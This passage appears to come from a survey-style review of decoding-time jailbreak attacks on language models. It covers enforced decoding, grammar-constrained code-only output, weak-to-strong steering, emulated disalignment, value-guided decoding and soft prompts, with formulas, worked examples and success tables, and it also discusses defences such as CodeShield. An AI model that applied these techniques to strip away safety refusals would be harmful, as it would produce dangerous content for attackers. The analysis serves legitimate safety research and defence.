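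Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed answers as successes, it will do so at least once in 100 failures about 87% of the time. Such errors probably account for much of the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table, since some of the answers that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent. The true rate is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, on an old model, and the manual reading followed no formal criteria.

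*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) recommends about three samples per prompt, because most of the additional failures appeared within the first few samples. But the study used very small models and crude judges, and a failure that occurs in 0.7% of samples would appear in a set of three only about 2% of the time. Three samples may be enough to catch common failures, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker who keeps sampling could obtain.

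*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting union coverage, the share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer under at least one tested setting. If a model gave unsafe answers to a different tenth of the prompts at each of five settings, the success rate at each setting would be 10%, but union coverage would be 50%. Testing five settings also gives the attacker five tries at each prompt, so the fair comparison is with five tries at the default setting.

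As a remedy, Howard and colleagues also propose software that begins each answer greedily and checks whether it opens like a known refusal. If it does, the user receives the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the draft and samples at the requested temperature. At a temperature of 2, the method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and typically added 2% to 4% to the response time for prompts the model didn't refuse. The method works only if the system's operator chooses to run it, and it can't help when the greedy answer is already harmful.

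### Requiring and forbidding tokens

Raising the temperature only makes a compliant answer more likely. Enforced decoding removes the element of chance. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, described it in a preprint whose published version appeared in 2024 as *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*. At a chosen position, the attacker adds a large number δ to the logit of the wanted token t:

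z′ₜ = zₜ + δ

The other logits stay the same. In the earlier example of the sleeping dog, "roof" had a logit of −1 and a probability of 1.9%. Adding 10 to that logit raises the word's probability to 99.8%. Subtracting a large number from a token's logit bans that token.

An attacker who chose every token would need to know the answer already, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues intervened at only a few positions. They forced a cooperative opening, which has the same effect as a prefill, and then monitored the rest of the answer. Whenever the model was about to write a word from a short list associated with refusing, the software replaced it with a word of opposite meaning.

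They tested four open-weight models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers. The full method obtained harmful answers to between 69% and 91% of requests. Without the word substitutions, the range was 64% to 84%, and without the forced opening it was 30% to 71%. The opening contributed most to the success rate, as the account of shallow alignment would predict, and the later substitutions added between 3 and 10 percentage points. Asking the model in the prompt to begin cooperatively worked almost as well on Vicuna but much less well on the other three models, because a model may not follow an instruction, whereas changing its logits forces the opening.

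The substitutions can make an answer false, which the success rate doesn't reflect because the judge assessed only whether an answer was harmful. In one of the paper's examples, they turned an accurate statement that insider trading is a crime into a claim that many countries permit it. A separate test asked the models for the contact details of people named in a public text collection. Between 88% and 100% of the answers contained something formatted as an e-mail address or telephone number, but the researchers established only that some of these details were real.

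### When only code is permitted

Grammar-constrained decoding also bans tokens, but developers normally use it to keep a model's output in a format that another program can read. A program that asks a model for the weather may need exactly two items, a city's name and a temperature, in a data format such as JSON. A friendly sentence before the data, or a missing bracket, can make the program fail. Developers therefore supply a formal description of the permitted output, which can be a list of allowed answers, a text pattern, a JSON template or the full grammar of a programming language (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *When Grammar Guides the Attack*).

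At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token i is

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, with the sum running over the tokens in A

Suppose a model asked for malicious code assigns a probability of 0.97 to starting a refusal, 0.02 to starting the requested program and 0.01 to starting some harmless code. If the grammar permits only code, it rules out the refusal, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The choice then depends only on the model's much weaker preference between harmful and harmless code, which safety training may never have changed.

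Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested this idea on ten models. They ran Meta's LLaMA3-8B and four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on their own hardware. They used commercial services to access OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7. The requests were malicious programming tasks, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. They used a standard Python grammar with nothing harmful in it.

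A language model judged whether each response was harmful and, separately, whether the code did what was requested. The table gives averages over both collections.

| Models | Harmful, no constraint | Harmful, code only | Carries out the request, no constraint | Carries out the request, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five hosted | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

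The increase was greatest for the hosted models, which had refused more often without the constraint. For GPT-5 on RMCBench, the harmful share rose from 32% to 55%, and for MiniMax-M2.7 from 20% to 86%. LLaMA3-8B barely changed on RMCBench, and on MalwareBench the constraint reduced the share of its code that carried out the request. An earlier attack that builds a special grammar for each request reached only 27.7% on the hosted models. This suggests the danger comes mainly from excluding refusals rather than from anything hidden in the grammar.

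The figures for code that carries out the request are more relevant to a would-be attacker, and they are much lower than the headline rates. They also come from a language model's judgment, not from running the programs. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 85% of a sample of 100 responses for this measure and on 87% for harmfulness.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to the constraint safely, with a placeholder statement that does nothing. When the researchers ruled out the placeholder with a slightly stricter grammar, GPT-5's share of harmful responses on RMCBench rose to 70%.

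Their proposed defence, CodeShield, teaches a model to respond to malicious requests with harmless code when it can't refuse in sentences. For each malicious request, the training data rank a refusal in sentences above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. The harmless examples are ordinary snippets, unrelated to the request, drawn at random from a large collection. Because they vary so much in structure, an attacker can't easily write a grammar that excludes them all and still permits a working malicious program.

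| Model under the code-only constraint | Original | Trained to refuse in sentences | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

The middle column is the best test of the paper's central idea, that a model taught to refuse in sentences has no way to refuse when only code is permitted. The idea holds almost completely for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where refusal training cut the harmful share to 5.4% when the model could write freely but hardly helped when it could write only code. The other two models kept part of the benefit, so some of what they learned about refusing evidently carried over into code.

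CodeShield also resisted attack fairly well when another model revised the grammar against it for up to ten rounds, with the share of harmful outputs never exceeding 12.6%. On ordinary programming tests, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by less than 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for LLaMA3-8B. The researchers call the loss acceptable, though that seems doubtful for LLaMA3-8B. They didn't test the defence on any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

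Formats other than code can also be risky. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that they used deliberately hostile format specifications to get harmful answers to more than 94% of requests on leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Training, testing and interface design

| Intervention | Access it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling settings | A service that offers the setting, or the weights | Testing |
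| Repeated tries at the default | Text only | Testing |
| Enforced decoding | Control of the logits, in practice the weights | Training |
| Grammar constraint | A service that accepts grammars, or the weights | Interface design and training |

Better training can make a model less likely to comply with a harmful request without ruling it out, so developers need to sample more than one answer per request to measure how often it complies. Enforced decoding exposes a weakness in training, because the model goes on to write harmful text after a few words of its answer are changed.

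A grammar constraint blocks the only form of refusal that the model has reliably learned. A provider could always permit a refusal outside the required format, but that would break the guarantee of valid output that developers use the feature for. Training the model to decline within the format keeps the output valid, but the customer then receives code that doesn't do what they asked and may not realise that the model has declined.

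## Steering word choice with a second model

Enforced decoding works only if the attacker decides in advance which words to force and where. A second model can make those choices automatically by adjusting the target's probabilities at every step of the answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to benign research that used small models to make a larger model's text less toxic, or to give the larger model some of the effect of fine-tuning without the cost. In 2024, they and two other groups used the technique to undo refusals.

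### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

Fine-tuning a small model to answer harmful requests is cheaper than fine-tuning a very large one, which takes expensive hardware. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small model and used it to steer a large one without changing the large model's weights.

The attack, which they published at the ICML conference in 2025, runs three models side by side. One is the large safety-trained target. The others are a small safety-trained model and an unsafe version of that small model, fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers. At each step all three receive the same request and the same unfinished answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. The attacker then samples from a new set of probabilities:

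p′(y) = p_large(y) × (p_unsafe(y) / p_safe(y))^α / Z

Here y is a candidate token, α sets the strength of the steering, and Z is the sum of the products over the vocabulary. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. The attack is equivalent to adding α × (ln p_unsafe − ln p_safe) to each token's logit.

The ratio measures how the harmful fine-tuning changed the small model's probability for each token. Where the two small models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and leaves the large model's probability unchanged. Suppose α is 1 and the next token can only begin a refusal, begin a compliant answer or do something else.

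| Next token | Large model | Small safe model | Small unsafe model | Ratio | Product | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.106 | 0.19 |
| Comply | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.556, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Steering lowers the large model's refusal rate from 95% to 19%. With α at 2, the rate would be about 0.3%.

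The steering fades once the answer is under way. Suppose the choice is now between three ordinary words. The small safe model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the small unsafe model gives them 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. The ratios between the two models' probabilities are all close to 1, so the large model's probabilities change only slightly, from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09. Zhao and colleagues had reason to expect this, because they had compared safe and unsafe versions of Llama-2 on 500 questions and found, like Qi and colleagues, that the two differed most at the start of an answer. Even at the start, the two versions shared about half of their ten most probable tokens.

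They describe the attack as an automated form of prefilling. The small models mostly determine the opening and the large model writes most of the rest, so the attacker doesn't have to compose an opening for each request. Running two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about a fifth to the computation. With a pair pruned to 1.3 billion parameters each, together less than 4% of the target's size, the attack still succeeded on 74% of requests.

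The attack requires access to the target's probabilities at each step, and all three models must share a vocabulary because the formula compares their probabilities token by token. Methods for matching tokens between vocabularies exist, but Zhao and colleagues used only models from the same family.

### What the 99% success rate measures

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on five target models, using two sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests) and MaliciousInstruct (100 requests). The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on every model.

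| Target | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, steered | MaliciousInstruct, no attack | MaliciousInstruct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 82.0% | 100% |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Vicuna, Baichuan2 and InternLM already complied with most requests without an attack, so only the two Llama models were a serious test of the method. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase also counted as a success. By that measure, picking the best temperature was nearly as effective as the method on Llama-2-13B, at 94.0% on AdvBench, and reached 80.3% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

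The two attacks differ much more in the severity of the answers they produce. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a sample of the AdvBench answers on a scale from 1 to 5. On Llama-2-13B, the steered answers averaged 3.84 and those from the temperature attack averaged 2.43. On Llama-2-70B, the averages were 4.07 and 1.75. These ratings are better evidence for the steering attack than the 99% figure, but they still call for some caution because the same table lists averages below 1 for a few other attacks, which the stated scale doesn't allow.

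The near-perfect success rate depends on the small unsafe model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the untuned base version of Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only 35% to 40% of requests, which they still call high. To reach the near-perfect rate, an attacker must first fine-tune a model that complies with almost everything. The one Zhao and colleagues used answered 96.5% of the AdvBench requests on its own, without a large model.

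Fine-tuning the target gave similar results. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B answered 93.7% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 99.4% for the steered one, while the fine-tuned Vicuna-13B's answers were rated slightly more harmful than the steered version's. Steering is therefore attractive because it takes less computation than fine-tuning when the target is very large. As a defence, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained Llama-2-13B to make harmful answers less probable. This lowered the success rate of attacks on the sampling settings by 20 to 40 percentage points, but it lowered the success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking by only 5 to 10.

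### Emulated disalignment

Attackers can reverse a model's safety training without fine-tuning if the developer has published both the base and safety-trained versions. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this by combining the two.

The derivation starts from a common mathematical description of alignment. Training is supposed to make a model π's answers score well on a reward r(x, y), which is high when y is a good answer to request x, while a penalty keeps the model close to its base version. In symbols, training maximises the average of

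r(x, y) − KL(π ‖ π_base)

The model that does this best is

π_align(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability is scaled up or down according to its reward, and Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = ln(π_align(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Anyone with both models can therefore work out how strongly training favoured one answer over another without seeing the developer's reward. Zhou and colleagues checked this on pairs of replies to harmful requests, in which people had labelled one reply as better than the other. In all four model families they studied, the recovered reward tended to be higher for the safe answers.

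To reverse the training, they put −αr in place of r:

π_reversed ∝ π_base × exp(−αr) ∝ π_base × (π_base / π_align)^α = π_base^(1+α) / π_align^α

The result favours answers that safety training made less probable. The formula is exact for whole answers, but nobody can list every possible answer, so the attack approximates it by applying it to one token at a time.

Suppose the base model refuses with probability 0.30, complies with probability 0.60 and does something else with probability 0.10, while the aligned model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. When α is 1, the attack squares each base probability and divides it by the aligned one, giving 0.10, 4.5 and 0.5. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the attacked model refuses 2% of the time and complies 88% of the time, while the base model alone complies 60% of the time.

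The division can also make the method fail. If the base model gives a meaningless symbol a probability of one in a thousand and the aligned model gives it one in ten million, the same calculation gives the symbol a score of 10, more than twice that of the compliant token. In the experiments, harmfulness first rose and then fell as α increased, while the text became repetitive and finally broke down into strings of symbols. Zhou and colleagues compare this to reward over-optimisation, in which a model trained too hard on an imperfect reward scores well on it but gets worse at what its designers wanted.

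The experiments used four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared the contrast method with three alternatives: instructing the base model to behave maliciously, giving the aligned model the same kind of instruction, and running the contrast with a benignly instructed base model in place of the aligned one. The table gives the average share of answers that automated judges flagged as harmful.

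| Model family | Base model alone | Aligned model alone | Contrast without the aligned model | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 and Vicuna | 19.5% | 5.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat | 21.3% | 2.1% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | 15.3% | 11.1% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca and Beaver | 27.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Zhou and colleagues say this doubles the base models' harmfulness, which is accurate for Alpaca but overstates the increase for the others, which was between 64% and 76%. They also report that their method had the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 evaluation subsets, which are combinations of four model families, three query collections, harmless or harmful queries, and two judges. The five exceptions all used harmful queries and were scored by OpenAI's moderation tool, which evaluates the answer without the question.

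Half of the queries were harmless, and the attack raised the harmful rate on those as well. On one collection of harmless queries, Llama-2's harmful rate rose from between 5% and 8% to about 23%. The attacked model produced an abusive rant when asked why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving, and its answer to a question about abandoned buildings drifted into offensive remarks about race. Both judges check for objectionable content, whether or not it is useful to anyone. The results clearly show that the method makes a model hostile, but they are weak evidence that it extracts useful instructions.

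### Whether releasing both versions adds to the danger

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their formula that the more effort a developer puts into safety training, the more an attacker gains by reversing it, and that publishing an aligned model alongside its base version may therefore cause unintended harm. They contrast this with Meta's stated view that releasing models openly, when done safely, benefits society.

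To test the claim, they trained a series of models with increasingly strong alignment and reversed each one. For most of the range, the safer the aligned model, the more harmful its reversed version, which was often worse than a model they had deliberately trained to be harmful. But reversing the most heavily aligned models produced short answers that did comparatively little harm, much less than those from direct harmful training. All the models learned from one preference dataset, and the safety score came from a reward model trained on the same dataset, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to commercial training.

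An obvious reply is that the base model has no safety training to reverse. Somebody who can download it already has a model that will answer harmful requests, and the aligned version is at most an accessory. Zhou and colleagues partly concede this, describing base models as strong starting points for harmful text. Their appendix makes the reply stronger still. With five examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the base models alone matched emulated disalignment without examples. (The attack itself had written those five answers, but a person could have written similar ones.)

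The aligned model still helps the attacker. Giving the attack the same examples raised its harmful rate further, and replacing the aligned model with a well-prompted base model lost much of the gain, even when the prompt included examples of safe answers. The aligned model doesn't have to be a version of the same base model. Base Llama-1 gave 33.5% harmful answers when contrasted with Llama-2-chat and 32.0% with Vicuna, which is derived from Llama-1.

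On balance the reply seems right about what matters most. Releasing the base model makes harmful output available to anyone who can write a suitable prompt, and also releasing the aligned version moderately increases the rate of offensive output for someone who already has the base model. Withholding the base model would block this attack, unless the attacker had another model without safety training that used the same vocabulary. It wouldn't protect the aligned model from attacks that don't need a second model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used only prefilling and abliteration against open-weight models with special safeguards against misuse, and raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

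### Predicting where an unfinished answer will end

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment both compare probabilities for the next token. In *Probing the Safety Response Boundary of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to predict how harmful an unfinished answer would be once complete. They call the model a cost value model and the attack that uses it Jailbreak Value Decoding.

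The method treats writing an answer as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices that each lead to a new situation. The state is the request plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token to it. Every step scores zero until the answer ends, when a separate model scores the whole text for harmfulness. The value of an unfinished answer is its expected final score. For example, if three in ten continuations of an opening were harmful and scored 1, and the rest were harmless and scored 0, the opening's value would be 0.3.

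The score comes only at the end, so training has to carry it back to the earlier positions. Wang and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate at each position towards a blend of the final score and the estimates at later positions. They trained on questions from SafeRLHF, a public dataset, paired with either the dataset's own answers or the target's. When a target almost never complied, they sampled many answers to each question to find some harmful ones.

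During the attack, the software takes the target's most probable next tokens and has the cost value model score the text that each would produce. It then shifts their logits:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + β(Vᵢ − V̄)

Vᵢ is the predicted harm after adding token i, V̄ is the average prediction over the candidates, and β is the steering strength. In the following toy example, the average prediction is 0.4.

| Next token | Logit | Predicted harm | Probability, no steering | Probability, β = 4 | Probability, β = 8 |
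|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | 0.1 | 0.936 | 0.621 | 0.138 |
| Comply | 1 | 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.341 | 0.834 |
| Other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.028 |

The method can only reorder tokens on the target model's own list of likely candidates. It can't introduce a word to which the target assigns almost no probability, which is the main difference from weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

### How much the steering achieved

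Wang and colleagues attacked Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct with 1,128 harmful questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave concrete content in response to the question, a stricter test than a phrase search. An answer that agreed to help but offered nothing more was a failure. An automated judge made the initial decisions, and people reviewed them.

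The paper's abstract highlights the result for LLaMA-2-chat 7B, the most resistant of the three models, which gave concrete harmful answers to 39.18% of the questions. That figure comes from one of three chat templates, the text layouts that mark where the question ends and the answer begins. The table gives the success rate for each template before and after steering.

| Target | Template A | Template B | Template C |
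|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 12.93% → 98.67% | 60.73% → 96.63% | 50.44% → 96.63% |
| LLaMA-2-chat 7B | 0.88% → 1.06% | 6.56% → 28.10% | 19.94% → 39.18% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.28% → 30.29% | 24.27% → 50.31% | 57.67% → 68.14% |

With template C, LLaMA-2 answered 19.94% of the questions without any steering, so the attack contributed about half of the headline figure. With template A, the attack raised the share of questions answered only from 0.88% to 1.06%, or two more questions out of 1,128. None of the three templates, as the paper gives them, is the chat format Meta used to train LLaMA-2-chat, and the unsteered figures suggest that changing the format weakened the model's refusals as much as the cost value model did.

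Steering reduced refusals much more than it increased harmful answers. With template A, it cut the share of LLaMA-2's answers that contained a refusal from 99.12% to 86.52%, but the additional answers without a refusal were nearly all useless. With template C, the steered model refused 22.16% of the time. Judging success only by the absence of a refusal would have given a success rate of almost 78%, twice the share of answers with concrete harmful content.

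Vicuna's results are the strongest evidence for the method. The attack's success rate on Vicuna exceeded 96% with every template, even where the unsteered model had answered only one question in eight. Vicuna usually complied once the steering had produced a suitable first token, such as the start of a numbered list. The openings that led LLaMA-2 to comply were more varied, with over 25 different kinds. In one case, the successful opening ranked only eleventh among the model's choices.

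Wang and colleagues also tested steering on answers that already had a cooperative opening. LLaMA-2 gave concrete harmful answers to 10.27% of the questions without steering and to 28.35% with it. Steering had hardly worked on the same template without the opening, so for this model the prefill and the cost value model were much more effective together than alone. For Vicuna, steering after the opening made almost no difference (69.80% and 70.68%). Both figures are well below the 96% or more that steering achieved when it also chose Vicuna's opening, perhaps because a fixed opening suits some questions badly.

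The paper gives no success rate for steering answers that begin with a refusal, only two examples. In one, the model objected to a request and then suggested alternatives. In the other, it refused outright, broke off with a stray German word, then started again on the same subject and complied. These cases show that steering can sometimes undo a refusal after the model has written it. In another example, however, LLaMA-2 began to answer a harmful question under steering and returned to refusing when the steering stopped, which would be unlikely if its training had affected only the first few tokens.

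Stronger steering made answers more harmful but less readable. With template B, increasing β raised the success rate on LLaMA-2 from 22.85% to 28.10%. The table reports the higher figure, although the paper names a weaker setting as standard for this model. On one question, an even larger increase produced garbled text that was still recognisably a refusal. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is well defended on that question, because its language became garbled while it was still refusing. They do not report how many answers became unreadable, so it is hard to tell how often the defence held in this way.

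Reversing the sign of the adjustment would steer a model away from harm, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists Jailbreak Value Decoding among the ways to improve safety. The contrast between a base model and its aligned version can also be used to steer away from harm. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that penalised tokens favoured by the base model, which kept the two models' predictions far apart throughout the answer. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) summarises SafeDecoding, in which the second model is a copy of the target with extra safety training.

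### Whose knowledge the answers contain

An attacker who has a small unsafe model can already get harmful text from it, so steering a larger model is worth the effort only if the answers draw on information stored in the larger model.

Zhao and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of this. Their introduction suggests that the arithmetic transfers harmful knowledge from the small model to the large one, while their results section says the attack exploits the large model's own knowledge. The formula fits the second account better. Suppose a technical answer depends on a figure, and the large model gives the right value a probability of 0.90 and a wrong value 0.10, while both small models give them 0.20 and 0.80. The ratio between the small models' probabilities is 1 for each value, so the large model's probabilities don't change. Errors that the small models share therefore cancel out.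 Their errors affect the answer only where the harmful fine-tuning changed the small model's factual predictions as well as its tendency to refuse.

The measurements give this some support. On AdvBench, GPT-4 rated the small unsafe model's own answers 3.47 on average, those of the steered 13-billion-parameter model 3.84, and those of the steered 70-billion-parameter model 4.07. The first increase is hard to interpret because the attack also exaggerated the difference between the two small models, and Zhao and colleagues found that exaggerating it more made the answers more harmful by itself. The increase from 13 to 70 billion parameters is clearer evidence because the steering was equally strong in both cases, but it is small.

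Zhao and colleagues also compared the wording of the steered answers with that of the small unsafe model's answers. The answers scored between 0.16 and 0.21 on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words and runs from 0 to 1, and they conclude that the large models weren't copying. But the answers scored between 0.79 and 0.87 on a separate measure of similarity in meaning. Two answers that make the same points in different words would produce this combination of scores. The figures rule out word-for-word copying, but they don't show that the large model added any information.

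Emulated disalignment uses no larger model, so the text reflects the base model's knowledge. The contrast may even make that knowledge less accessible, because the reward recovered from the two models includes everything that post-training encouraged, such as clear and relevant answers. The attack reverses those improvements along with the refusals, which would explain the abusive replies to harmless questions.

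Jailbreak Value Decoding appears to offer the best guarantee that the text is the target's own, because every token comes from the target's list of probable candidates. The guarantee weakens as the answer gets longer. With ten candidates at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible answers, and a cost value model that steers strongly enough can greatly influence which one is produced. It favors text that looks harmful, whether or not that text is correct. In the attack on LLaMA-2, the cost value model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-chat 7B, the same size as the target.

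A more direct test would steer the large model on harmless technical questions that it normally answers correctly and the small model doesn't, and check whether its answers are still correct. The FAR.AI team ran a similar test for prefills. The main experiments on these three attacks measured refusal and harmfulness instead, so it is still unclear whether steering preserves a large model's expertise.

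### Results on newer models

All the targets in these three papers date from 2023. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct later evidence in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*. They ran weak-to-strong jailbreaking on three models from 2024 to compare it with their own new attack.

Their attack combines elements of emulated disalignment and Jailbreak Value Decoding. It learns a safety reward from an aligned model's responses to harmful requests rather than from a published pair of models. It then subtracts that reward from the target's scores as the answer is written, adjusting words unrelated to safety little or not at all. Limiting the adjustment in this way is meant to prevent the loss of readability that comes with strong steering. A reward learned from Llama 3.1 also worked against models from other developers.

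The table shows the results on AdvBench. Success again means that the response contains no refusal phrase, and the ratings are GPT's judgments of severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Target | Weak-to-strong, success | Weak-to-strong, rating | Reward stealing, success | Reward stealing, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1% | 2.41 | 85.2% | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | 68.8% | 1.38 | 67.7% | 1.46 |
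| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 1.34 | 46.3% | 1.49 |

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking no longer had a success rate close to 99%. It did better on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with success rates of 83.5%, 81.0% and 52.0%, but its average rating never exceeded 2.64 on either collection. Gemma's results suggest that many of the successful answers had little substance. Even if every refusal had received the lowest rating, the answers counted as successes would have averaged only about 1.55.

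The steered text was also much less fluent. Qian and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less accurately. For successful answers from Llama 3.1 on AdvBench, it was 838 under weak-to-strong jailbreaking and 19 under their own attack. They had an interest in outperforming the older method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would. The target models were also small, so the comparison doesn't test the original claim that a weak model can steer a much stronger one.

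There seem to be no published measurements of these three attacks on the large reasoning models released since 2025. Such a model might refuse in its final answer even after steering had corrupted its reasoning, as several did after prefills in the FAR.AI study. An attacker would also need access to the target's probabilities and either a small model with the same vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) cautions that attacks of this kind may weaken when a commercial interface hides those probabilities. Someone who has the weights can use a prefill, which requires neither a second model nor the probabilities and obtained harmful answers to nearly every request from many recent open-weight models. Steering with a second model would be the better choice only if it produced more accurate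 or more detailed answers, and researchers have not shown that it does on any current model.

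## Soft prompts as optimised inputs that are not words

A soft-prompt attack changes the model's input, whereas steering with a second model changes the scores from which the decoder picks each token. The attacker adds a few calculated vectors to the request, and the model then writes its answer as usual. Researchers first developed soft prompts to adapt models to new tasks with little compute, and the attack uses the same mathematics.

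### Adapting a model without changing its weights

Suppose a company wants one large model both to sort customer complaints and to answer questions about its products. Fine-tuning the model separately for each job would leave the company with two full-size copies to store and run. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed keeping a single copy with frozen weights and training only a short series of vectors for each job. The software puts these vectors, S, in front of the embeddings of the ordinary input, X, and training looks for the S that maximises

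ln P(Y | S, X)

where Y is the correct output. To improve S, the software computes a gradient, which gives, for every number in S, the rate at which a slight increase would raise or lower that quantity. It adjusts all the numbers slightly in the helpful direction and repeats the calculation.

Lester and colleagues tested the method on Google's T5 models with eight language-understanding tasks. At 11 billion parameters, tuned prompts matched full fine-tuning, although a prompt of five vectors holds only 20,480 trained numbers. Fine-tuning did better on smaller models. The largest model also did well with a single vector, which suggests that a large model needs only a small signal to produce a behaviour it is already capable of.

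The trained vectors usually match no word. When training started from the embeddings of a task's possible answers, those answers typically remained the nearest real words. Beyond that, the researchers couldn't interpret the prompts.

### Making a compliant opening likely

Schwinn and colleagues turned this method against refusals. In their attack, x is a harmful request, y₁ … yₘ is an agreeable opening for the answer, and e is the set of added vectors. The software searches for the e that minimises the loss

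L(e) = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, e, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model opens with exactly those tokens. Suppose the opening has three tokens, to which the model initially gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. The model writes the opening 0.4% of the time, and the loss is 5.5. If optimisation raises the probabilities to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the model writes the opening 81% of the time and the loss falls to 0.2.

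The attacker doesn't need to know the harmful answer, because the objective includes only its opening. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had already used this shortcut in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). Optimising a whole answer would require generating it token by token and then calculating backwards through every step, whereas a fixed opening takes one pass through the network. The researchers found that once a model began with harmful text, it continued with no further interference, as the account of shallow alignment would later predict.

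A prefill supplies the opening of the answer, whereas a soft prompt makes the model likely to generate that opening itself. The added vectors also stay in the model's context for the rest of the answer, so they can influence later tokens, including where the model might otherwise return to refusing.

### Why vectors are easier to search than words

*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, explains that a soft prompt turns a discrete search into a continuous one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. The gradient helps only a little in choosing among them, because it describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing one token with another is a jump.

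A toy model makes the difference visible. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, and the only two words in the language have embeddings of 0 and 1. Let the logarithm of the odds that the model complies be

4 − 50(e − 0.4)²

The model complies 1.8% of the time with the word at 0, less than once in a million tries with the word at 1, and 98.2% of the time at 0.4, which corresponds to no word. An attacker who may use any number can start at 0 and follow the gradient in small steps to 0.4. An attacker restricted to words follows the same gradient to the word at 1 and gets a worse result. Rounding 0.4 to the nearest word leads back to the word at 0 and its 1.8% compliance rate. Schwinn and colleagues ran into this problem with real models, where replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens didn't produce effective prompts.

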